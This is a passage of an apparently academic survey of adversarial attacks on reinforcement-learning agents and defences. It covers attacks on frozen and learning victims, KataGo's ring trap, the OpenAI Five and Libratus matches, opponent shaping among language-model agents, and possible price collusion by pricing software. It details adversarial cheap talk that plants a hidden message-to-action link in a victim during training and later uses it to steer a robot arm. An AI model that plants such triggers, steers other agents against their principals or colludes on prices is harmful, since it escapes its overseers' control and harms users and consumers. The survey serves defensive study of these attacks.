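Another test hid the victim from the attacker. In You Shall Not Pass, this reduced the win rate of Gleave and colleagues' attack only from 56 to 48 per cent. Much of that attack must therefore be a routine that the attacker can carry out without watching the runner, and such a routine depends on the runner continuing to respond in the same way. In Sumo Humans, however, hiding the victim reduced the attacker's win rate from 22 per cent to zero.

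### The Go program KataGo

The robots were competent but not superhuman. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any person. They again trained an attacker against a frozen copy of the victim. This attacker also searched ahead, using the victim's own network to predict the victim's replies.

The paper reports that the attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Ma and colleagues cite a lower figure, over 77 per cent, and add that the attacker loses to ordinary amateurs. The attacker beats KataGo by drawing it into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late to prevent the group's capture. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attack also worked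 on Go programs that the attacker had never trained against.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One repeated the cycle of attack and retraining many times, and the other used a different type of neural network from KataGo's. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped trap.

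The Go results differ from those for the runner, whose second attacker needed a new method. Individual attacks stopped working after the Go victim changed, but the underlying weakness survived several rounds of retraining and a new kind of network. The fixed-victim assumption matters less for a weakness like this, since an attacker who understands it can expect to find a version of the attack that works on the next release. Each later test still let the attacker train against a frozen copy of the victim, so these tests do not show how the attacker would fare against a program that kept learning during the attack.

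### Attacks that still assume a fixed victim

Attack papers have moved to larger games but still keep the victim fixed. In 2024, Ma and colleagues presented SUB-PLAY, an attack method for attackers that see only part of the state. Their victims are teams of predators in a simple two-dimensional world, and the attacker controls the prey. The attack sorts situations by how many predators the prey can see and trains a separate policy for each. When observations went missing at random, it cut the victims' performance to 52 per cent of its normal level on average. Training the attacker took 2.4 per cent as long as training the victims.

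The attack still worked when the prey could not see the predators, just as the blocker's attack worked when it could not see the runner.

Ma and colleagues also tried the attack on predators that follow simple hand-written rules. These predators caught the attacking prey more often than ordinary prey in all five settings, in one case in 31 per cent of episodes rather than 26, because the attacking prey had learned to flee at top speed, which led to more captures against these predators. The attack still reduced the number of collisions in most settings, because the prey escaped quickly after the first. This is an experimental counterpart to the rock-paper-scissors example, since an attack trained on one victim helped a different one when measured by catch rate.

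To test whether the victim has to be fixed, Ma and colleagues gave it a set of policies to switch between. If the attacker had trained against the whole set, switching changed the attack's effectiveness by less than 0.3 per cent. If it had trained against only a third of the set, effectiveness fell by about 13 per cent on average over 30 tests, with results ranging from a 43 per cent fall to a 10 per cent rise. They conclude from the first result that the fixed-victim assumption can be relaxed. That holds for a victim that switches among policies the attacker has trained against. None of those policies changed in response to the attack, so the test provides little evidence about a victim that learns.

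*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2025) includes a fixed victim in its problem definition. Its method uses a language model to write four candidate reward functions for the attacker. The attacker trains briefly with each, the language model picks the most effective, and the process repeats for four rounds. The comparison is fair only if all four attackers face the same victim. The method also looks for the moments when a mistake by the victim does the most damage. In Sumo Humans, forcing random actions at those moments raised the victim's failure rate from 65 to 88 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the same number of randomly chosen moments. These weak moments could change if the victim were retrained.

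In Peng and colleagues' October 2025 paper, the attacker controls apparently neutral agents, such as a car that is not involved in the victim's manoeuvre. They do argue for the assumption that the victim's policy is fixed. They say the owner of a fleet of driving agents cannot respond quickly, because retraining and re-testing the fleet takes years. This is reasonable for software updates, but not for the human drivers in their example.

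The attack reduced the victims' winning rate by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving scenarios. When the researchers froze the attackers and retrained the victims on one map, the victims' winning rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent under attack but fell from 95 to 35 per cent without one. An owner might well refuse to release the retrained version, which supports the assumption that the victim's policy stays fixed, however long retraining takes.

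### What a win against a frozen victim measures

Training an attacker against a frozen policy gives a lower bound on that policy's exploitability, and Gleave recommends using this bound to test safety-critical policies. If an attacker stops the runner in 86 per cent of games, the runner's worst-case chance of crossing the line is at most 14 per cent while its policy stays fixed. This holds whether or not a real attacker would behave that way.

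Such a bound can be very loose. The 2022 and 2025 papers both reran the attack of Gleave and colleagues before testing their own, with these winning rates:

| Game | Original attack, 2022 rerun | Best attack, 2022 | Original attack, 2025 rerun | New attack, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48% | 89% | 68% | 91% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56% | 68% | 51% | 85% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 73% | 37% | 65% |

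Gleave and colleagues reported the 86 per cent for You Shall Not Pass from the best of five training runs, and both reruns fell at least 30 percentage points short. A tester who had seen only a result of 51 per cent would have badly underestimated how exploitable the runner was.

How long a weakness lasts is a separate question, and the results depend heavily on which side trained last. The first attacker beat the retrained runner in only about 10 per cent of games, but a new attacker won as often as the first originally had. Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested PATROL, a defence for two-player games. The defended victim won 82 per cent of games against the known attacker, but 38 per cent after the attackers had retrained and their number had changed. To measure how long an attack lasts, researchers would have to score the same attack against successive versions of the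 victim, or let both sides learn and add up the damage over the whole period.

These experiments also leave the original policy of a hijacked co-player untested, because the attacker has full control throughout.

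## Experiments in which the co-players keep learning

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a learning opponent with a frozen one. The attacker removes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses, as a platform might do by withdrawing a software interface. The attacker doesn't control the opponent, but an opponent that keeps learning can discover how to exploit the restricted victim.

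### A learning opponent and a frozen one in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player puts in one chip, receives a jack, queen or king, and may pass or bet one more chip. The victim acts first and has six decision points, two for each card. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action at each decision point. Training alternates between 500 hands of learning and one update of the attacker's deletions, for 20 to 30 cycles.

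Kujur ran the attack in two ways, and the victim kept learning in both. In the co-adaptive version, the opponent also kept learning. In the other version, the opponent played from a fixed copy of the table from before the attack.

The victim averaged −0.975 ± 0.09 chips per hand against the learning opponent and −0.841 ± 0.36 against the frozen one. Kujur concludes that co-adaptation amplifies the attack, but the gap of 0.134 is small relative to the uncertainty in these averages. Kujur does not say what the ± means in this comparison or how many runs it covers. If the figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals, as in the paper's main Kuhn results, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.24 to 0.51. If they are standard deviations over five or ten runs, the gap is only about one standard error. The comparison therefore does not show that a learning opponent does more harm,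 though it does not rule out a large effect.

Kuhn poker is also an awkward game for this test because the victim has only two actions at each decision point, so deleting one leaves it no choice. The victim's score of −0.975 is almost the same as the −0.98 that Kujur reports when the attacker deletes an action at all six points, which suggests that the victim had no choices left in this test either. With all six deletions, the attacker learned to make the victim call a bet with a jack, the worst card, and fold a king, the best one. A perfect opponent would win about 1.17 chips per hand from such a victim. A victim without choices cannot adapt, so the learning opponent would face a fixed policy, as attackers do when they train against a frozen victim.

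Leduc poker, which has three actions and two betting rounds, gives stronger evidence. Without deletions, the victim averaged +0.05. When the deletions applied only at test time, so that neither player had adapted to them, it averaged −0.58 ± 0.18. When both players kept learning under the deletions, its average fell to −2.65 ± 0.30. If anything, the victim's own learning should help it, so the opponent's learning probably explains most of the additional loss. The test can't confirm this because it never lets only one player learn.

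Kujur's main finding is that learned deletions harm the victim more than random ones. In the largest version of Leduc poker, with 5,531 decision points, they reduced the victim's payoff 4.8 times as much. In Kuhn poker, the victim averaged −1.01 under learned deletions and −0.24 when the attacker instead replaced the actions the victim chose.

### Jammers and transmitters that both retrain

In wireless communication, transmitters and jammers both have a practical reason to keep learning. In *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020) trained a transmitter, the victim, to pick one of 16 channels in each time slot. Only two channels are good at any time, and the good pair changes in a regular pattern. Without interference, the trained victim picked a good channel about 95 per cent of the time. The attacker,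 another learning agent, can jam one channel per slot. It has no advance information about the victim's choice and no access to the victim's network.

Jamming also gives the victim a reason to learn a new policy, which could make the attack useless. The attacker therefore works in cycles:

1. It listens without jamming until it has learned the victim's pattern.
2. It starts jamming, and both sides keep learning. Once the victim's accuracy falls below 30 per cent, the attacker goes on jamming but stops learning, because a failing victim is a poor guide to which channels matter.
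3. When the victim's accuracy recovers to 30 per cent, or after 2,000 slots, the attacker stops jamming so that the victim returns to its old policy. The attacker then reloads its own original policy, retrains for 200 slots and attacks again.

The victim in the main test chose a random channel 10 per cent of the time, which helped it adapt. Its accuracy under attack still averaged only 14 per cent. Choosing channels blindly would find a good one 12.5 per cent of the time, so training gave the victim almost no benefit. Wang and colleagues do not compare this attacker with one that jams continuously, so the contribution of the pauses is unknown. The attack does show that each hostile action gives a learning victim information it can use later, which is not a concern when the victim is frozen.

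The victim can exploit the attacker's learning too. In one defence, the victim trained a model to imitate the attacker, and the model chose the same channel as the attacker 82 per cent of the time. Whenever the model predicted that the attacker would jam the victim's preferred channel, the victim picked a channel at random, using fixed probabilities. The victim's accuracy rose to about 90 per cent.

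In a second study, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021) had two transmitter–receiver pairs share four channels, two of which the attacker could jam. The attacker first faced victims whose policies had stopped changing. After 20,000 slots of training, 4 per cent as many as the victims had trained for, it cut their combined transmission rate from 8.4 to less than 1.5.

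The victims then began to retrain while the attacker kept learning. Their transmission rate fluctuated for a long time before it collapsed, after slot 600,000 in one run and at slot 1,550,000 in another. The researchers attribute the collapse to the victims' shared reward. With two channels jammed, the pairs often interfere with each other, so the reward can be high when one pair transmits and the other stays silent. The network learns to assign a high value to silence and eventually selects it far more often than transmitting.

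The victims' own learning caused this failure, so letting a victim adapt is not automatically safer than freezing it. To remedy this, the researchers saved versions of the victims during retraining, before the collapse, and rotated among the eight that behaved least alike. The average rate then rose above 5, better than under random jamming. In one run, the attacker's network collapsed instead.

### Attacks on the learning process

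An attacker can also plan for the victim's learning instead of trying to keep up with it. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023), the attacker can only add a message to what the victim observes, much as someone might rent a billboard that appears in a self-driving car's training data. The message is a fixed function of the current state and affects neither the rewards nor the environment's dynamics.

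Lu and colleagues prove that such messages can't affect a victim that starts with the same policy for every message and stores a separate table entry for each combination of state and message. Updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. But a neural network uses the same weights in many states, so learning in one state can damage its behaviour in another.

To find harmful messages, the attacker tries a rule on a new victim, lets that victim train from scratch, and scores the rule by how little reward the victim earned during training. It then adjusts the rule and repeats. In Cartpole, where the victim balances a pole on a moving cart, this took about 8.4 million victims but only two hours on four graphics processors.

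Victims that trained with the attacker's messages did far worse than other victims in Cartpole and in tasks with a pendulum and a robot arm. In Cartpole, what the network learned from the early part of an episode interfered with what it learned from the later part. When the researchers reversed the attacker's goal, its messages helped victims learn faster.

Another experiment tested an attacker that kept learning while the victim learned. This attacker had the advantages of training against the victim's current policy and being able to send random messages, but it did less harm than the fixed attacker because the victim eventually learned to ignore it. The fixed attacker had trained on how victims change over a whole training run, while the learning attacker considered only the victim's current policy. A fixed co-player can therefore be more dangerous than a learning one if it was already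 optimized against the victim's learning process.

The messages can also prepare the victim for a later attack. In the robot-arm task, the victim was learning to reach for a blue circle. The attacker's messages during training created a hidden link between messages and movements. After training, the attacker sent different messages that used this link to direct the arm to a yellow circle. The attacker controlled the arm almost as well as an agent trained to move it directly, even though the attacker had never trained against that victim.

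The attacker in Mohammadi and colleagues' work has more power because it controls a co-player while the victim trains. It commits the co-player to a single policy, chosen so that the victim's best response is the behaviour the attacker wants. This reverses the usual attack on a frozen victim, since here the victim adapts to a fixed adversarial policy.

In a navigation task with nine states, the co-player's default policy is to always go left, and the attacker wants the victim to always go right. The victim does well when the two agents' actions match. The researchers varied the attack budget, which works as in the partial-control model but applies during the victim's training. As the budget fell, the attack had to depart further from the default policy, and below some level the method found no successful attack.

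The default policy protects the victim here because it keeps going left. If the co-player also benefited from matching actions and kept learning, it might start going right once the victim did. The attacker could then need less control than the experiment suggests.

For larger tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues alternated between training the attacker and training a simulated victim, which received five times as many episodes. When they replaced the learning victim in these simulations with one that had fixed random parameters, the attack became less successful in a one-dimensional pushing game but performed about as well in the two-dimensional version.

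### Opponent shaping

*Opponent shaping* means choosing a policy partly for its effect on what the other player learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method for this known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' policies. An ordinary learner improves its own value, V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. LOLA improves the value it expects after the opponent has taken one learning step:

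V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂)

Here ∂V₂/∂θ₂ is the direction in which the opponent's value increases fastest, and η is the opponent's learning rate. This direction depends on θ₁, so LOLA accounts for how a change in its own policy would alter the opponent's next step.

In an invented game, two players choose effort levels x and y. Player 1 earns 3y − x, and player 2 earns (3x − 1)y. An ordinary learner in player 1's position accounts only for the 1 it loses per unit of effort, so it reduces x. But player 2's next step changes y by η(3x − 1), where η is its learning rate, so player 2 increases its effort faster when player 1 works harder. If player 1 accounts for this step, another unit of effort gains it 9η − 1, which is positive if η is greater than 1/9.

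The result depends on knowing how fast the opponent learns. If player 1 assumes that η is 0.2 when it is 0.1, player 1 increases its effort even though each extra unit lowers its payoff by 0.1. *COLA* (2022) makes this point about LOLA in general and adds that LOLA assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner. This assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes it can influence the other without being influenced in return.

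In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in most cases. LOLA also earned the highest return in that game when it played against a range of other learning algorithms. Its return was only about average in repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. This fits the theoretical result that an opponent can't push a no-regret learner below the value of a zero-sum game in the long run, although the experiment didn't test that result directly.

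LOLA needs the opponent's parameters or, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes, an estimate of them based on the opponent's behaviour. Later *model-free* methods need neither. They treat many of the opponent's updates as one long episode and reward the shaping agent for its total return, so it can learn by trial and error which behaviour steers the opponent's learning in the agent's favour. But the shaping agent has to update more slowly than its opponent.

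*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies a model-free method to language models. The shaping agents steered other language-model agents towards outcomes that benefited the shaper in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken (where each player wants the other to give way). They also encouraged coordination in a modified prisoner's dilemma and in the stag hunt, where both players gain most by cooperating but cooperating alone is risky.

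Matching pennies is the most relevant case for security, because the shaping agent gains only what the learner loses. These language models have no proven no-regret guarantee, so the theoretical protection does not apply. In the other games, a shaping agent may benefit from leaving its partner reasonably well off, as an extortionate strategy does.

### Co-players that adapt within an episode

Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against a frozen one and showed that a co-player with frozen weights can still be shaped if it adapts through memory. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player that defects alone earns 2, while its partner loses 1.

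The new agent earned about 0.9 per round when trained with a method that plans ahead using a learned model, and about 1.25 with a simpler method that learns directly from rewards. The second figure is more than an agent earns from mutual cooperation, and it leaves the frozen agent with at most 0.5. The difference between the methods is hard to interpret because each new agent faced a frozen agent trained with the same method as itself. The planning method may have made the frozen agent harder to exploit or the new agent worse at exploiting it.

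The researchers then trained two exploiting agents against each other. Each tried to get the other to cooperate on unequal terms, and both moved towards cooperation. With the simpler training method, some pairs later returned to defection.

Agents could also learn to cooperate without this staged training. Weis and colleagues trained agents against another learning agent in half of their episodes and against random fixed strategies in the other half. Both training methods led to cooperation across ten runs. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told each agent which kind of opponent it faced, the agents learned to defect. They no longer needed to work out how their opponent behaved, so they did not develop the adaptability that made mutual influence possible.

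These results make it hard to classify adaptation as good or bad for a victim, because the same ability that let one partner exploit an agent helped two learning agents cooperate. The agents were small recurrent networks playing a single game. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models could develop similar behaviour, since they already adapt in context and train on varied tasks, but they did not test this.

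### Learning speeds chosen by the experimenter

All of these studies set the speed of adaptation as part of the design:

| Study | Who adapts | Speed set by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Kujur | The victim, the attacker and, in one version, the opponent | 500 hands between attacker updates |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | Victim and attacker | Attack cycles of up to 2,000 slots, with 200 slots of retraining |
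| Lu and colleagues | The victim during training, the attacker between victims | A complete training run for each victim before the attacker updates |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | A simulated victim and the attacker in turns | Five times as many episodes for the victim |
| Weis and colleagues | The frozen agent within a game, the new agent between games | 100 rounds per game |

None of these speeds was measured in real co-players, and the results could depend heavily on the speeds chosen. The jammer's 2,000-slot limit, for example, works only if the victim needs longer than that to settle on a new policy. To find out when a frozen opponent is a reasonable approximation, researchers could repeat an attack with opponents that update every 100, 1,000 or 10,000 episodes.

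These experiments would also need more runs. Most of the tests that report their number of runs use five or ten, and Lu and colleagues' error bars show variation among ten victims of a single trained attacker, not among attackers. If the spread in Kujur's Kuhn experiment is typical, an experiment would need roughly 60 to 160 runs of each version, depending on what the reported ± means, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.134. Kuhn poker is small enough for an ordinary desktop computer to complete these runs in a day or two.

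Larger games would take longer, but they would leave the victim with real choices to adapt. They could also include the case that matters most for partial control but that none of these studies tests, in which an attacker hijacks some of a co-player's actions while the co-player's original policy keeps learning.

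## Records of deployed systems: whether real co-players adapt

Researchers choose how fast each side can learn in an experiment, but when a company opens a system to the public, people learn at their own pace and can share what they find.

### Four days against OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one character, try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, plays a whole team with five copies of one recurrent network. It trained by self-play, with 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

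OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions on 13 April 2019. From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play against it in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that beating one champion team does not show how a policy copes with creative or unfamiliar play. OpenAI ran the Arena to test this, so the players had much the same task as an attacker.

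OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. That figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some before the main game began. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent.

Twenty-nine teams won the remaining 42 games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten of them. The other 28 teams won the other 32, so at least 24 of those teams won only once.

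The team with ten wins won them in a row, using the same strategy each time. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how it worked:

- The players avoided large fights, which were the program's strength, and attacked along separate paths.
- They killed the program's computer-controlled soldiers before these could reach the team's base. Buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy soldiers are near.
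- They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. The program was slow to defend its main building, so they could destroy it quickly once it was exposed.

The team with the longest winning streak had almost certainly found a real weakness, as human players did with KataGo. Some of the 3,193 teams were bound to do better than others, and people naturally noticed the longest streak. But a team with an even chance in every game would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, and most teams' chances were far below even. The average win rate does not show how serious the weakness was.

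The players could repeat their strategy because the program did not learn from it. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off learning, so every team played the same version. Berner and colleagues report that the training run ended on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed, so OpenAI may have continued training a separate copy. Answering questions on Reddit, an OpenAI team member with the username nadipity listed learning from game to game as one of the advantages humans had over the program.

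People needed very little experience to use this advantage. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that players spent an average of two and a half hours against the program, enough for about three full games, and that one person spent nearly 30 hours. All the Arena games together equaled about 12 minutes of the program's self-play. Players also discussed the program's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, so a team could try ideas that others had learned from losing.

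Even so, there is little sign that the public as a whole got better at beating the program. The first human win came in game 459, just over six hours after the Arena opened. WIN.gg counts three successful teams in the first 1,000 games, compared with about four if the 29 successful teams had been spread evenly over the event. Stronger and weaker teams may also have played at different times, which would make a trend hard to detect.

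Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found exploits that were easy to carry out. The winners' ratings support this, since the 115 players who beat the program averaged 6,500, and OpenAI (2019) puts 5,000 at about the 95th percentile. Adaptation by co-players was therefore a serious problem in a few games and hardly noticeable in the rest. A defender could reasonably ignore it only if they cared about average performance and did not need a worst-case guarantee.

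The Arena also shows why it can be impractical to keep a victim frozen. Dota 2's developer regularly changes the game's rules, and nadipity explained that each change required more training, which was one reason OpenAI couldn't leave the program open to the public. During ten months of development, OpenAI modified the network more than 20 times while preserving what it had learned. It moved to a new version of the game only eight days before the match with the world champions. A manufacturer may be able to leave a robot's policy unchanged for years, as Ma and colleagues argue, but only if the robot's environment doesn't change much either.

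### A bot repaired between matches

Two years earlier, OpenAI had tested a simpler Dota 2 bot that played one-on-one, and had changed it while professionals were still trying to beat it. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a day-by-day account of the tests at that year's world championship.

On the Monday, a professional player, Pajkatt, won one of his three games by buying a healing item unusually early. OpenAI had trained the bot on only a few dozen sets of purchases, and this was not one of them. The developers added it and continued training. On the Thursday, the bot beat Sumail, a top one-on-one player, in all six games, and he called it unbeatable. He then won two of three games against the previous day's version. This suggests that the bot had improved in a day, but Sumail had also just had six games of practice, so his own learning may explain some or all of the difference.

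Meanwhile, the Wednesday version had learned through self-play to lose a lot of health at the start of each game. This looked like a fault, and the developers considered going back to an older version before they realised that the bot was baiting its opponents into attacking too aggressively. The bot had adapted to the other bots it met in training, but it was about to play people. The developers used Monday's version for the opening until further self-play had taught the bot to counter the trick.

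OpenAI also let visitors play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. The visitors found three kinds of exploit. One was to make the computer-controlled soldiers chase them around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell. Another was to buy two items that gave an early speed advantage. The third was to kill the bot at the very start with several well-aimed attacks, which took a lot of skill.

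OpenAI expected it could fix these weaknesses much as it had fixed Pajkatt's trick. But developers can make such repairs only after someone reveals a weakness, and the victim remains exposed until the repair is finished. OpenAI's developers could retrain within days because a bot that only plays games needs no safety validation.

### Poker professionals and overnight repairs

In January 2017, four professional poker players played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against the program Libratus over 20 days. Libratus also changed during the match, but by an automatic procedure. Much of the $200,000 prize money depended on how well each professional did, so all four had good reason to look for its weaknesses.

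Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus computed a strategy before the match by playing against itself in a simplified version of the game that allowed only certain bet sizes. In the early betting rounds, it usually rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest size in that version. Treating $101 as $100 does little harm, but the right response to $150 may be quite different from the right response to $100 or $200. A professional could therefore look for bets that fell well between the allowed sizes. In later rounds, Libratus calculated a separate response during the hand to each bet size that was missing from the simplified game.

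The overnight repairs dealt with the gaps in the first betting round:

1. At the end of each day, Libratus counted the bet sizes that the four professionals had used most.
2. It chose three of them, based on how common they were and how far they were from the sizes it already knew.
3. It spent the night computing a strategy for each.
4. In the morning, it added those strategies whose calculations had settled down sufficiently.

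At three repairs a night, Libratus could have made at most 57 over the 19 nights between playing days. The professionals' play in effect showed the program where repairs were needed. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* mentions that observers speculated during the match about how Libratus was improving from day to day.

Libratus's repairs used strategies intended to work against any opponent, so they would not become useless if the professionals changed their approach the next morning. Libratus did not mainly try to exploit the professionals' mistakes because, as Brown and Sandholm explain, a program that departs from balanced play to exploit an opponent usually becomes exploitable itself. Libratus also had a riskier kind of repair that assumed an opponent would use a particular bet size. It applied this repair only if the opponent used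 that size most of the time.

The program also varied its bet sizes to make learning harder for the professionals. When it began calculating its strategy afresh during a hand, it raised or lowered all its later bet sizes by a random amount of up to 8 per cent, so the professionals faced slightly different bets each time.

Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets) and beat each professional individually. Brown and Sandholm call this a massive victory and note that both sides adapted during the match. No frozen copy of Libratus played the same professionals, so nobody can tell how much of the margin came from the repairs. Without them, the program was already strong against a leading earlier program that did not adapt. Its precomputed strategy lost to that opponent by 0.008 ± 0.015 big blinds per hand, but Libratus won by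 0.063 ± 0.028 when it also calculated during play.

Brown and Sandholm also measured how exploitable a program can become when it assumes its opponent's policy is fixed. Some earlier poker programs recalculated their strategy late in a hand on the assumption that the opponent had been following the precomputed strategy. An opponent can exploit this by playing differently. The researchers tested the method in three smaller poker games where they could compute exploitability exactly. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower numbers are better.

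| Late in the hand, the program | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recalculate | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Recalculates and assumes a fixed opponent | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Recalculates with protection against any opponent | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Assuming a fixed opponent gave the best result in the small two-round game, but in the larger one it made the program almost ten times as exploitable as not recalculating. The protected method improved on no recalculation in all three games. Libratus still used the unprotected method once per hand, when it first reached the third betting round, because that method often works well and needs less preparation.

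A similar choice arose over actions that the precomputed strategy took only rarely. Removing them turned the loss of 0.008 against the earlier program into a win of 0.018 ± 0.021, though the uncertainty is too large to be sure of an improvement. Brown and Sandholm report that removing rare actions generally helps against programs that don't adjust, but makes the strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. They did not do this in the last two betting rounds when Libratus played the professionals, giving up a possible gain against a static opponent to be safer against an adaptive one.

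### Petrol stations that price by software

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how automatic pricing software affected competition in a real market, among petrol stations in Germany. They did not know when individual stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in each station's pricing behaviour. Most of these changes occurred around 2017, when the software became widely available.

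Stations that buy pricing software may differ from those that don't in ways that could also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used decisions by a brand's headquarters to predict which of its stations would adopt the software. This works if headquarters act for reasons unrelated to conditions at individual stations. It would not remove the effect of any other change a brand made at all its stations at the same time.

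In the 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors, adopting the software raised profit margins by 9 per cent, but only where a station had local competitors. The most informative results come from markets with exactly two stations, where average margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. An increase of that size would turn a margin of 10 cents a litre into 12.8 cents.

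A company that tried the software against a rival still using its old methods would therefore have seen no change in average margins and could have concluded that the software had little effect on competition. That conclusion would have been wrong once the rival adopted the software too.

The rise in margins does not by itself prove that the programs learned to avoid competing. Two learning programs might learn that each price cut leads the other to cut its price too, so that neither gains by going first. But two fixed rules that quickly matched each other's prices could also raise margins. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study by two of its authors, also discusses possible collusion among stations that use the same software.

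Both stations in such a market earn more because drivers pay higher prices, and neither station is attacking the other. The theoretical limit on how much an adaptive opponent can take from a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game does not protect those drivers, because the stations' interests are not opposed and the drivers are not players in the game.

The markets where only one station adopted the software are closer to a control group than anything in the Dota 2 or poker matches. But the other station could still respond to its rival's prices, so these markets don't provide a comparison with a fixed-policy co-player.

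## Defences for static and for adaptive co-players

If a victim's policy maximises its worst-case reward against a fully controlled co-player, the victim doesn't need to predict how that co-player will adapt. In large games, nobody can compute such a policy exactly. Some defences approximate it, while others guarantee less in the worst case so that the victim gets higher rewards against the co-players its designers expect.

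### Training towards an equilibrium

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, consider a company that releases a game-playing agent and an attacker who then trains against it. Their defence looks for a Nash equilibrium (π*, σ*) of the two-player zero-sum game, which satisfies

V(π, σ*) ≤ V(π*, σ*) ≤ V(π*, σ)

for every victim policy π and every opponent policy σ. The right-hand inequality is the security guarantee, because it means that no opponent can push the value of π* below V(π*, σ*). If π* acts on the current state alone, the guarantee also covers a co-player that learns.

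Alternating training is the obvious way to find such a pair, but it can fail to settle on one. The victim retrains against the latest attacker, then the attacker retrains against the latest victim. Guo and colleagues show that this process cycles endlessly in matching pennies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. Over the whole cycle, the victim shows each side of its coin half the time, which is the unbeatable mixture, but the latest version on its own loses every game to the next attacker. Ten rounds of alternating training also failed to settle on a fixed pair of policies in You Shall Not Pass, Pong and StarCraft II.

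PATROL trains several pairs of policies at once, two in the main experiments. Each round has three steps:

1. For each victim policy, the method finds the opponent in the population that does best against it.
2. The victim policy trains against that opponent with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Each opponent policy trains in the same way against the victim policy that is hardest for it.

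After the last round, the policies play one another and the method keeps the strongest on each side.

Guo and colleagues prove that this process converges to an approximate equilibrium if the value function is smooth and the learning rate stays within certain limits. One step of the proof also assumes that the population is large enough to include the strongest possible opponent. This is a strong assumption for a population of two. A victim that copes with both opponents could still lose to a third, as Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner lost to its second attacker.

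One of the paper's own toy games shows how training can stop at the wrong place. Player 1 chooses x to minimise, and player 2 chooses y to maximise, the payoff

x³ − 9x² − 2x³y²

with both numbers between −50 and 50. The paper lists (6, 0) as the equilibrium, and PATROL converges to it. The payoff there is −108. If player 1 moves to x = −50 while y stays at 0, the payoff drops to −147,500, so with this formula and these ranges (6, 0) is stable only against small changes. A policy found this way can look safe until an attacker tries something very different.

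The larger experiments are more encouraging. The researchers froze victims in six games, including the four robot games of Gleave and colleagues, and used two methods to train new attackers against them. The attackers won less often against PATROL's victims than against victims from self-play, although the difference in Sumo Ants was negligible. On average, they also won less often than the opponent each PATROL victim had trained with. PATROL's players also did better in ordinary play. In Kick and Defend, a previously published robot won 12 per cent of games against one of them and 52 per cent against the self-play equivalent. PATROL's training took 41.5 hours in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 24 for self-play.

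A guaranteed minimum win rate can still be low. In You Shall Not Pass, PATROL's player on one side won only 24 per cent of games against PATROL's player on the other. If the two players formed an exact equilibrium, no defence could guarantee that side more than 24 per cent. The guarantee also applies only to the two-player zero-sum game in which the victim trained, so it did not cover Peng and colleagues' test of PATROL, which changed the number of attackers.

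### Making the attacker train for longer

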